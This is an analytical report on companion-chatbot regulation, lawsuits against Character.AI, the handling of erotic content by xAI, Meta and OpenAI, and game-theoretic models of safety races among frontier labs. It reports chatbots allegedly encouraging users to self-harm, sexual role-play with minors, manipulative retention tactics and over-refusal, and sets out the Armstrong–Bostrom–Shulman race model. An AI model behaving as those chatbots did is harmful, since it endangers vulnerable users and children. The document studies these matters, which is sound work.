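The Fair Access to Banking Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further by covering card networks as well as large banks. Both would have to base refusals on measurable risks instead of reputation. A network could presumably still require age checks, because selling sexual content to children carries legal risk. A ban on lawful role-play between adults would be much harder to defend, and any limit on that content would have to come from legislators.

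## Can law and liability set a floor for all firms?

Courts and legislators can reach firms that don't need an app store or a card network. In the two-app game, a lawsuit can change a firm's choice by raising L, the amount a permissive app expects to pay for harm. A legal duty can change it by binding every rival at once, as an app store's rule does. Both depend on finding the firm and making it pay or comply.

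### The families' lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company had failed to stop him from developing an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). More families sued, and their claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

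Product liability matters most for refusal rules because it treats the chatbot as a designed product, so a jury can decide that a missing self-harm filter or a useless age check is a defect. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

No jury heard these cases. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida court gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contain no admission of liability, and the terms are secret.

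Secrecy weakens the deterrent because a rival considering looser rules needs to estimate L, and it can't tell whether these five cases cost $5 million or $500 million. No appeal court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, so the next family may have to argue the point again.

The lawsuits probably influenced Character.AI, which barred under-18s from open-ended chat while it was fighting the suits. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility this way. Meetali Jain objected in the same article that an age limit does not change firms' reasons for building manipulative chatbots, which can harm adults too.

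After the settlement, Character.AI and the families' law firm jointly promised to push the rest of the industry towards similar standards. This was in the company's interest as well as children's, because a firm that has already tightened its rules gains if its rivals have to do the same.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky sued the day after the settlement filing. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI promised safety for children while exposing them to sexual role-play and encouragement to self-harm. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the state later added claims that chatbots had advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. No court has ruled on these allegations.

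Kentucky wants $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). About 1.3% of Americans live in Kentucky. If the same share of Character.AI's 2.1 million declared under-18 accounts belonged to Kentuckians, they would hold about 28,000 accounts. One violation per account would cost the company $56 million, roughly what its two winning bidders have offered for its assets. A court might count violations very differently.

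Kentucky also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, personally. They had worked on LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Google chose not to release. The complaint quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything", while a startup could "just move faster". The state picked these remarks to make him look reckless, but they fit the newcomer's advantage in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model quite well, because Google had more to lose than a startup did.

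Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, one character claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave an invalid licence number. The state wants a court order to stop such claims. The order would directly change what the chatbot must refuse, and it would apply however little money the firm had. It could also produce over-refusal, if a cautious filter stopped a surgeon in a hospital drama from saying she was qualified.

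### Firms that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why liability has little effect on firms with few assets. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores the part of any potential harm that exceeds its assets. It therefore takes too little care and may enter a risky business that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

Suppose that a self-harm filter costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million harm from 2% to 1%. The filter prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether a firm buys it depends on what the firm owns. (The numbers are invented.)

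| Firm's assets | Most it can lose | Expected saving from the filter | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| $2 million | $2 million | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 | No |

This assumes that every harm leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in four does, the richest firm's expected saving falls to $12,500 and it won't buy the filter either.

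Small sites are probably the least likely to face a lawsuit. A family would have to find the chats, identify an operator who may live abroad, and hire a lawyer. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings have no reason to sue a site that earns $100 a month.

Families and states can partly get around this problem by suing a richer company. The families' lawyers argued that Google was responsible because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology there. A one-person site has no such backer, but it uses a hosting company, a payment processor and often a model supplier. Making those companies liable would give them a reason to police small sites, but also to drop lawful ones, as payment processors already do with adult content.

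Shavell later examined compulsory insurance as a remedy. An insurer that would have to pay the $5 million could charge a site with the filter $50,000 a year less, so the site would buy the filter. A site with revenue of $1,200 a year could afford neither the filter nor the insurance, so it would have to close or break the law.

### What bankruptcy does to claims

A large firm can also become judgment-proof. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A US bankruptcy filing automatically freezes most lawsuits against the company. People with claims over past injuries must then seek a share of what the company's assets raise, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. The winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, less than the debt, although the app's buyer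 may take over some of what the company owes.

Despite the freeze, a state can generally continue a case that enforces its laws, but it can't collect a money penalty outside the bankruptcy. The freeze also normally protects only the bankrupt company, so Kentucky can probably keep pursuing the founders.

The company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The new owner would be liable for harm the app causes after the sale, but would inherit as few of the old claims as the law allows. This probably raises the sale price, which helps creditors. It also means that an app can keep operating under an owner who is not liable for harm it caused before the sale.

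Some people with claims may never hear about the case. Character.ai told the court that its 163 million current and past users were not creditors (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). It planned to inform them through its blog and app instead of by email, so a teenager who left after the ban could easily miss the news.

State attorneys general are also worried about the app's future rules. They pointed out that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They asked for nine conditions on any sale, but the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The court could still add conditions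 when it approves the sale.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that, before the sale, the court should establish whether the company used children's chats unlawfully to train its models. There is precedent for a harsh remedy. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models it had built with data that its Kurbo programme had improperly collected from young children. The threat of losing a model could deter even a firm with no cash if it built the model itself, but a site that runs a downloaded model could replace it the same day.

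### What the new laws require

Legislators can also require safeguards before anyone is hurt. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The UK's Online Safety Act is older and wasn't written with companion chatbots in mind.

| | California | New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of AI companions | Services where users share content, search services and pornography providers |
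| What the product must refuse or block | Self-harm content for everyone; sexual images and urging sexual acts for known minors | Nothing specific, but it must detect and address signs of self-harm | Illegal content, and children's access to pornography and other harmful content |
| Notices to users | That the chatbot is AI, if users could be misled; a reminder every three hours for known minors | That the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours | Mainly clear terms of service |
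| Penalty | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The reminders will probably do little. Character.AI's average user spent two hours a day on the app, and only the top 1% of OpenCharacter users spent three hours or more, so most people will never reach the three-hour mark. A notice also costs a firm almost nothing and drives few users away, so it has little effect on competition over refusals.

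California's self-harm rule has more force because it requires a protocol for preventing harmful replies and lets injured users sue. In the game at L = $3, an extra cost of 57 cents per user per month stops an app from loosening first. One successful $1,000 claim a month for every 1,750 users would add that much. For two apps that are already permissive, it would take one claim a month for every 625 users. Real claims may be much rarer, since users have to prove an injury.

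Neither state law restricts sexual role-play between adults. California's rule for minors is narrow. It covers sexual images and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so an explicit written story might fall outside it. The rule applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives a firm a reason not to ask. California's Digital Age Assurance Act is meant to make it harder for firms to claim ignorance from 2027 by having phones and app stores pass on users' age ranges, but a site that users reach through a browser could still avoid learning their ages.

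Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that are due to take effect in January 2027. Both restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors in a conversation, which could cover some of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues measured when users said goodbye. Laws that deal only with refusals and notices don't address these tactics.

### Congress, the FTC and Ofcom

The GUARD Act, which two US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide, with fines of up to $100,000. The Act would set a floor because it would apply to every firm and would not let firms rely on self-reported birthdays. It was not in force in October 2026, when the attorneys general were still describing Character.AI's limits as voluntary.

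The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or an enforcement case, but it doesn't require anyone to tighten their rules. Character.AI was the only specialist companion firm on the list, so the inquiry put no direct pressure on the small sites.

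Ofcom can fine firms and ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to cut them off. Those orders could work against a foreign site that ignores fines. But Ofcom's powers depend on how a chatbot works. The Online Safety Act covers an app where users publish characters for each other, but a private chatbot that doesn't search the web can fall outside it. The Act's age-check rule for sites that publish their own pornography also exempts text-only material, so a site could need strong age checks for an explicit picture but not for an explicit written scene. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots, which would still not affect most lawful role-play.

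### China's rule for the whole market

China went further. In April 2026, its internet regulator and four other departments issued rules for chatbots that imitate people, and these took effect on 15 July. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), they ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes several other requirements:

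- Chatbots must not manipulate users' feelings in ways that lead them into questionable decisions.
- They must not generate content that could trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors.
- Services must warn users about relying on them too much.
- Replacing social interaction can't be one of a service's aims.

A draft published in December 2025 was more specific about some safeguards. It would have required firms to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide.

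These rules govern an app's relationship with its users as well as its individual replies. An app could refuse every sexual request and still break them by making users dependent on it. The rules are also vague, since a companion app needs some attachment from users to succeed.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew companion services. Alibaba closed the companion feature in its assistant, Qwen, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance gave users of Doubao until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, another of its apps. The two apps' servers aren't connected, so users doubted that their characters would be the same.

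Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, contrasts this approach with America's, which mostly relies on courts after the damage is done. The rules removed companion chatbots from some of China's biggest general assistants, but Maoxiang, which specialises in AI characters, stayed open, so the title overstates what happened.

Those companies had good reason to be cautious. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, so a feature that might break a vague rule wasn't worth endangering the whole app. Steam made a similar choice when it dropped some adult games to protect its other sales. A specialist app can't drop companions without closing, so it has to find a way to comply.

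### Grief, protest and other apps

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend and cried for days after losing him. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others urged people to call the companies and the authorities. Several people suspected that the government wanted women to have more children.

Some users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. One woman, surnamed Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character based on her ex-boyfriend. She moved the data to Maoxiang and then paid to recreate the character on a third platform, but neither version felt the same.

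These cases show that some users moved, but nobody seems to have counted how many did, or how many went to foreign apps or ran a model on their own computers. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubted that the rules would seriously set back the industry, since companies were already working on alternatives.

China's experience shows that a common rule can make several large rivals tighten their restrictions at the same time, but not that total harm fell, because that also depends on how much use moved to services that didn't tighten.

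### What a floor costs

**Adults lose things they value.** One Doubao user told Sixth Tone that her companion had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". Chen's chatting had become an addiction that made her cling to a past relationship, yet she said she would gladly pay to have the character back. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that improving the rules for platforms would be better than bans. She wants companies to let users save memories, move characters and mourn them.

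A narrower law that required only age checks and a self-harm protocol would avoid much of this loss, because adults could still have a romance with a chatbot. In the US, it would also be easier to defend in court than a ban on lawful fiction. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025, partly because adults could still see the material after proving their age.

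**Age checks create privacy risks** because companies that collect identity documents can lose them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a company that handled its customer support. The danger is greater for companion chatbots, because a leak could connect someone's name to their sexual fantasies or thoughts of suicide. Having a separate company confirm only that a user is over 18 would reduce that risk, provided it kept no record of which app requested the check.

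Safety requirements cost small firms more per user. If an age check and a self-harm filter cost $50,000 to set up, an app with five million users pays one cent per user. A site with 400 users pays $125 per user, though it might earn only 25 cents a month from each. Some careful small developers would have to close, leaving the large firms with less competition.

Legislators could exempt small firms. China's draft did something similar by setting a threshold for one type of security assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But a full exemption would spare the same firms that lawsuits can't deter. A better compromise would excuse small sites from reports and audits but still require them to check ages and respond properly to a suicidal user. A site that can't afford even those measures is probably staying open only because other people bear the harm it causes.

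## Did the makers of general-purpose chatbots follow the companion apps?

xAI, Meta and OpenAI all make general-purpose chatbots, and between 2023 and 2025 all three moved towards romantic or sexual chat. Meta and OpenAI had far more users than Replika or Chai, and more to lose. If permissive rivals could pull even companies like these along, that would be strong evidence of a race to the bottom.

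The order in which companies loosened their rules doesn't show whether one influenced another. A company may loosen its rules after a rival does because it fears losing users, or because both noticed the same demand. Executives' private statements are better evidence, as is what each company did once looser rules began to hurt it.

### xAI's animated companions

In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to the Grok app for SuperGrok subscribers, who then paid $30 a month. The best known was Ani, a young woman drawn in an anime style. Users raised an affection score by talking to her, and a high enough score unlocked lingerie and more sexual conversation, so subscribers could make Ani refuse less by chatting more.

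Elon Musk's public reasons for adding companions to Grok had little to do with rivals. He called them a "cool feature" when he announced them, and the following month he predicted that they would raise the birth rate. In February 2026, however, the Washington Post reported that Musk had pushed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and that xAI had loosened its controls on sexual material as part of that effort.

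That is evidence of a push for users, but not of a decision to match a particular competitor. xAI entered the market late and had a small share of it, much like the newcomers in the economic models. By October 2025 it was selling erotica through both Ani and a "spicy" video generator, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* (2025).

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically, which leaves sex between fictional adults alone. In January 2026, under pressure from politicians and Apple, the company restricted edits to photographs of real people. Musk said that month that Grok's adult setting should still allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films. xAI thus tightened a rule that protects outsiders and kept the content its subscribers were paying for.

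### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Meta can't have been copying Ani, because it began putting AI characters into Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in 2023, before Ani launched. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed staff to loosen the characters' guardrails to make them more engaging. Employees quoted him as saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." According to the report, Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

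Reuters later reported a similar complaint, that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Both accounts rely on people inside the company, and Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the quotation is accurate, it is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that fear of competitors loosened a company's rules. But the competitors he named were social networks, and he seems to have feared missing the next big product rather than losing users to Replika.

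In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, a document of more than 200 pages that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and describe a child's attractiveness. They prohibited it from describing sexual acts to a child during role-play, or describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them.

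No published evidence connects those rules on children to a rival. Children's accounts bring in little subscription revenue, but Meta earns its money from advertising and has long wanted teenagers to spend more time in its apps. In court filings made public in January 2026, New Mexico also alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta replied that the state was quoting selectively.

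At the end of August 2025, soon after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and it limited which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. These changes followed publicity about children and mostly did not restrict adults' romantic role-play.

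### OpenAI's promise

In August 2025, a month after Ani's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Cleo Abram that his company had not "put a sex bot avatar in GPT, yet". MediaPost reports that he thought such an avatar could increase use but would go against OpenAI's policies.

Two months later, Altman promised erotica for verified adults from December. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), he was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out and appealed to a principle of treating "adult users like adults". He also wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people's mental health, making it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

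That is partly a complaint about over-refusal. But OpenAI had banned erotica on purpose, so allowing it would have meant changing a rule as well as correcting mistakes.

Competition is a plausible but undocumented cause of the promise. Altman knew that sexual content could attract users, and xAI was already selling it. According to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, rivals had also been closing the technological gap with OpenAI. The report gives this as background, and the reasons Altman gave concerned his own users.

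OpenAI's planned "adult mode" was narrower than xAI's product. It would have allowed erotic text, which an OpenAI spokesperson compared to "smut" rather than pornography. OpenAI was also training its models to discourage users from forming an exclusive bond with the chatbot, whereas Ani's affection score rewarded attachment.

OpenAI first delayed the launch of its NSFW chatbot from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again to work on higher priorities. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, and the company confirmed this, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

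### The advisers' warning

OpenAI's outside council on well-being includes psychologists and neuroscientists. At a meeting in January 2026, members warned that erotic chat could lead users to form unhealthy attachments and could reach minors. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council unanimously opposed the plan for erotic chat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

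The remark connected two risks that refusal rules usually treat separately. A chatbot could follow its rules on sex and still become so important to a user that its failures in a crisis would do more harm. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. One came from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. In that case, OpenAI blamed "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product.

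Employees had raised similar concerns. Internal documents listed compulsive use, emotional dependence, a gradual move towards more extreme material and the replacement of real relationships. Some staff also doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted the company's mission.

### Twelve million children

OpenAI planned to rely on software that predicts a user's age from their behaviour. The Next Web reports that it misclassified about 10% of users in internal tests. NDTV reports that, at one stage, it classified about 12% of minors as adults.

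Roughly 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the software had still treated 12% of them as adults after launch, that would have been about 12 million people. Many of them would never have asked for erotica, but 12 million is nearly six times the number of Character.AI accounts in the US with a declared age under 18.

OpenAI could have caught more children by treating doubtful cases as minors, but it would then have restricted more adults. ChatGPT has perhaps 900 million adult users a week, so wrongly restricting even 5% of them would leave 45 million people to accept the restrictions or prove their age. Requiring identity documents from everyone who wanted erotica would have let fewer children through, but it would have reduced users' privacy and probably driven away many customers.

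### Teaching a model to write only lawful erotica

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found this harder to reverse than they expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest. The Next Web describes these scenarios as illegal and reports that engineers struggled to filter them out.

Hundreds of permissive models are free to download, but making a model permissive is easy mainly for a firm that doesn't much mind what else the model will write. OpenAI wanted a model that would write an explicit scene between two adults, refuse the same scene if a detail made it unlawful, and do so reliably for hundreds of millions of people. A small site can offer explicit scenes without refusing the unlawful ones, and few outsiders will notice.

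### "Relatively small upside"

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Available figures support the view that the upside was small. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. Qian and colleagues' estimates imply revenue of $1.1 billion for all companion platforms, and adding all of that would have raised OpenAI's revenue by less than a tenth.

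An adult mode might have earned more than this by attracting people who had never tried a companion app, or by keeping subscribers who were tired of refusals. But role-play makes up a tiny share of ChatGPT messages, which suggests that few people choose ChatGPT for it, even allowing for the effect of the ban.

The decision was also part of a wider cutback. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora. Investors wanted the company to concentrate on a "super app" that combined ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. OpenAI might have shelved the adult mode as a distraction even without the safety concerns.

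OpenAI said it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Decoder reports that staff had discussed scrapping the project. In September 2026, there was still no launch date and the restrictions remained, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI's documents from the previous month support the same conclusion. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for the August versions of its models, gives results on deliberately difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to OpenAI's rules on sexual content in 91.4% of replies, down from 97.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI therefore described a separate safeguard meant to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. The model had become more permissive, apparently by accident, but the safeguard kept the product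 strict.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It applies to users who give an age in that range and to users whom the age-prediction software classifies as minors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

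OpenAI's rules for minors also forbid first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. Its chatbot could therefore refuse a 16-year-old who wanted to fight a duel in a pirate story. Some teenagers may go elsewhere for such stories, as some did when Character.AI barred them.

The August system card was the first in which OpenAI published tests of its rules for minors. The tests measured how often the models followed those rules on difficult prompts.

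| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The company also reports that none of the differences from the GPT-5.5 models was statistically significant. The 17-point rise on eating disorders would normally be significant unless the test had fewer than about 50 cases, so the statement may be a mistake.

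GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The largest gains were again on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests while handling harmful ones more safely. Competition gives OpenAI a good reason to make that kind of improvement.

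An outside test of the finished product was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play as promised, but failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert.

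The age check also failed. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged the claim. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The Institute takes some funding from companies whose products it assesses, but it keeps control of its findings.

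OpenAI's scores and the Institute's results are compatible. OpenAI measured how the model replies once the system treats a user as a minor, while the Institute also tested whether the system treated users as minors in the first place and whether alerts reached parents. OpenAI's adult mode, if launched, would have depended on the same kind of age prediction to keep children out.

### Anthropic and Google

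Anthropic prohibits erotic chat and depictions of sex acts in its usage policy, and limits its chatbot, Claude, to adults. Google prohibits material made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions for purposes such as education and art. It has another reason to be strict because it offers its chatbot, Gemini, to teenagers and to younger children whose parents supervise the account.

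Users can form romantic relationships with general-purpose chatbots that ban explicit scenes. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who wasn't looking for a companion when she began using AI for small tasks, such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude that she called Theodore. Her case is weak evidence of what Anthropic intends to allow, but it shows that general assistants can compete with companion apps for emotionally attached users without loosening their rules on sex.

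### Why OpenAI turned back and xAI did not

The reporting on OpenAI names the people who objected and gives their reasons. No comparable account explains why xAI kept its companions, so any comparison must rely partly on inference.

xAI had less to lose. OpenAI already had a huge audience, including about 100 million minors, and was trying to win business customers. An erotic mode would have brought it relatively few new users and put much more at risk. For xAI, which was trying to stand out among larger rivals, a companion that the others refused to offer was a reason for people to subscribe.

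Who controlled each company also mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Musk could overrule objections at xAI more easily than Altman could ignore investors, staff and an advisory council. Yet Zuckerberg controls Meta just as firmly, and Meta still tightened its rules after outsiders read them. xAI also backed down over images of real people. Publicity about identifiable victims, especially children, prompted all three companies to act, whoever controlled them.

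OpenAI also stopped before launching anything, so it avoided the kind of revolt that Replika faced. To stop, xAI would have had to take Ani away from paying subscribers, some of whom had spent months raising her affection score.

OpenAI held back its adult mode because it expected looser rules to cost more than they would earn. A simple race to the bottom would have pushed it to launch, since permissive rivals remained and its technological lead was shrinking. OpenAI has kept the option of trying again, and its expectation could change if age checks become reliable or the market for erotic chat grows much larger.

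## What does this market suggest about safety competition among frontier labs?

OpenAI shelved its adult mode in March 2026 and cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, six months later. Both decisions put caution ahead of a launch, but they affect users very differently. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can be cautious by refusing certain requests or by testing a model for longer and perhaps never releasing it. Users notice a refusal at once and can try a rival within minutes, but if a lab withholds an upgrade, they still have the same product as the day before.

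Most of the evidence on users' demand for looser rules concerns refusals. Pasch's voters judged replies and Kireyev's users left after reading one, but users see no replies from a model that a lab withholds. A lab that withholds a model loses users mainly if a rival releases a better one in the meantime, and those users leave for a more capable product, whatever its rules.

Other safety decisions are just as hard to see. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this. Few ChatGPT users could have detected either change from their conversations.

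### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without customers, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

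Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let s be a team's safety level, e the hostility between teams, and μ how much capability matters. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams are added and as they grow more hostile. It rises with μ, because cutting safety raises a team's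 chance of winning by less when capability matters more.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest throughout. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Public information is safer than private information in the last two columns, but at e = 1 it is more dangerous once μ is above 1.

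Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a race with one finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may instead race indefinitely to stay ahead, and that followers sometimes do better than leaders because they can copy the leader's research. Being first is then worth less. The model also counts only the winner's precautions, whereas several labs sell models at the same time and any of them could cause harm.

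Teams in this model skimp on safety because it saves time, even if nobody wants a less safe AI, whereas companion firms loosen their refusal rules because some customers ask them to. Frontier labs could therefore race to lower safety even if companion firms don't, or the reverse.

### When labs can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, asked when rivals could agree to be careful while still competing on research. In their framework, a company is careful if

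p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here p is how likely the company thinks its rival is to be careful. Its payoff is a if both are careful, b if only it is, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. In the two-app game at L = $4, for example, an app does better with strict rules if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be strict.

Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other and gain a lot from shared caution. It also helps if they gain little by cheating, lose little when a rival cheats, and would all suffer badly if everyone abandoned caution. Frontier labs have an unusually strong reason to fear that last outcome, because a large enough disaster would harm their own staff and owners too.

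Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive. These pressures are weaker on AI companies. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and failures may harm people other than the buyers.

The harm may also exceed what any company or insurer could pay. If a lab with $500 billion in assets took a risk that could cause $5 trillion of damage (both invented figures), it could lose at most a tenth of that amount. For a disaster that large, even the richest lab is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court would award), much like a companion site that earns $100 a month.

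### The two markets compared

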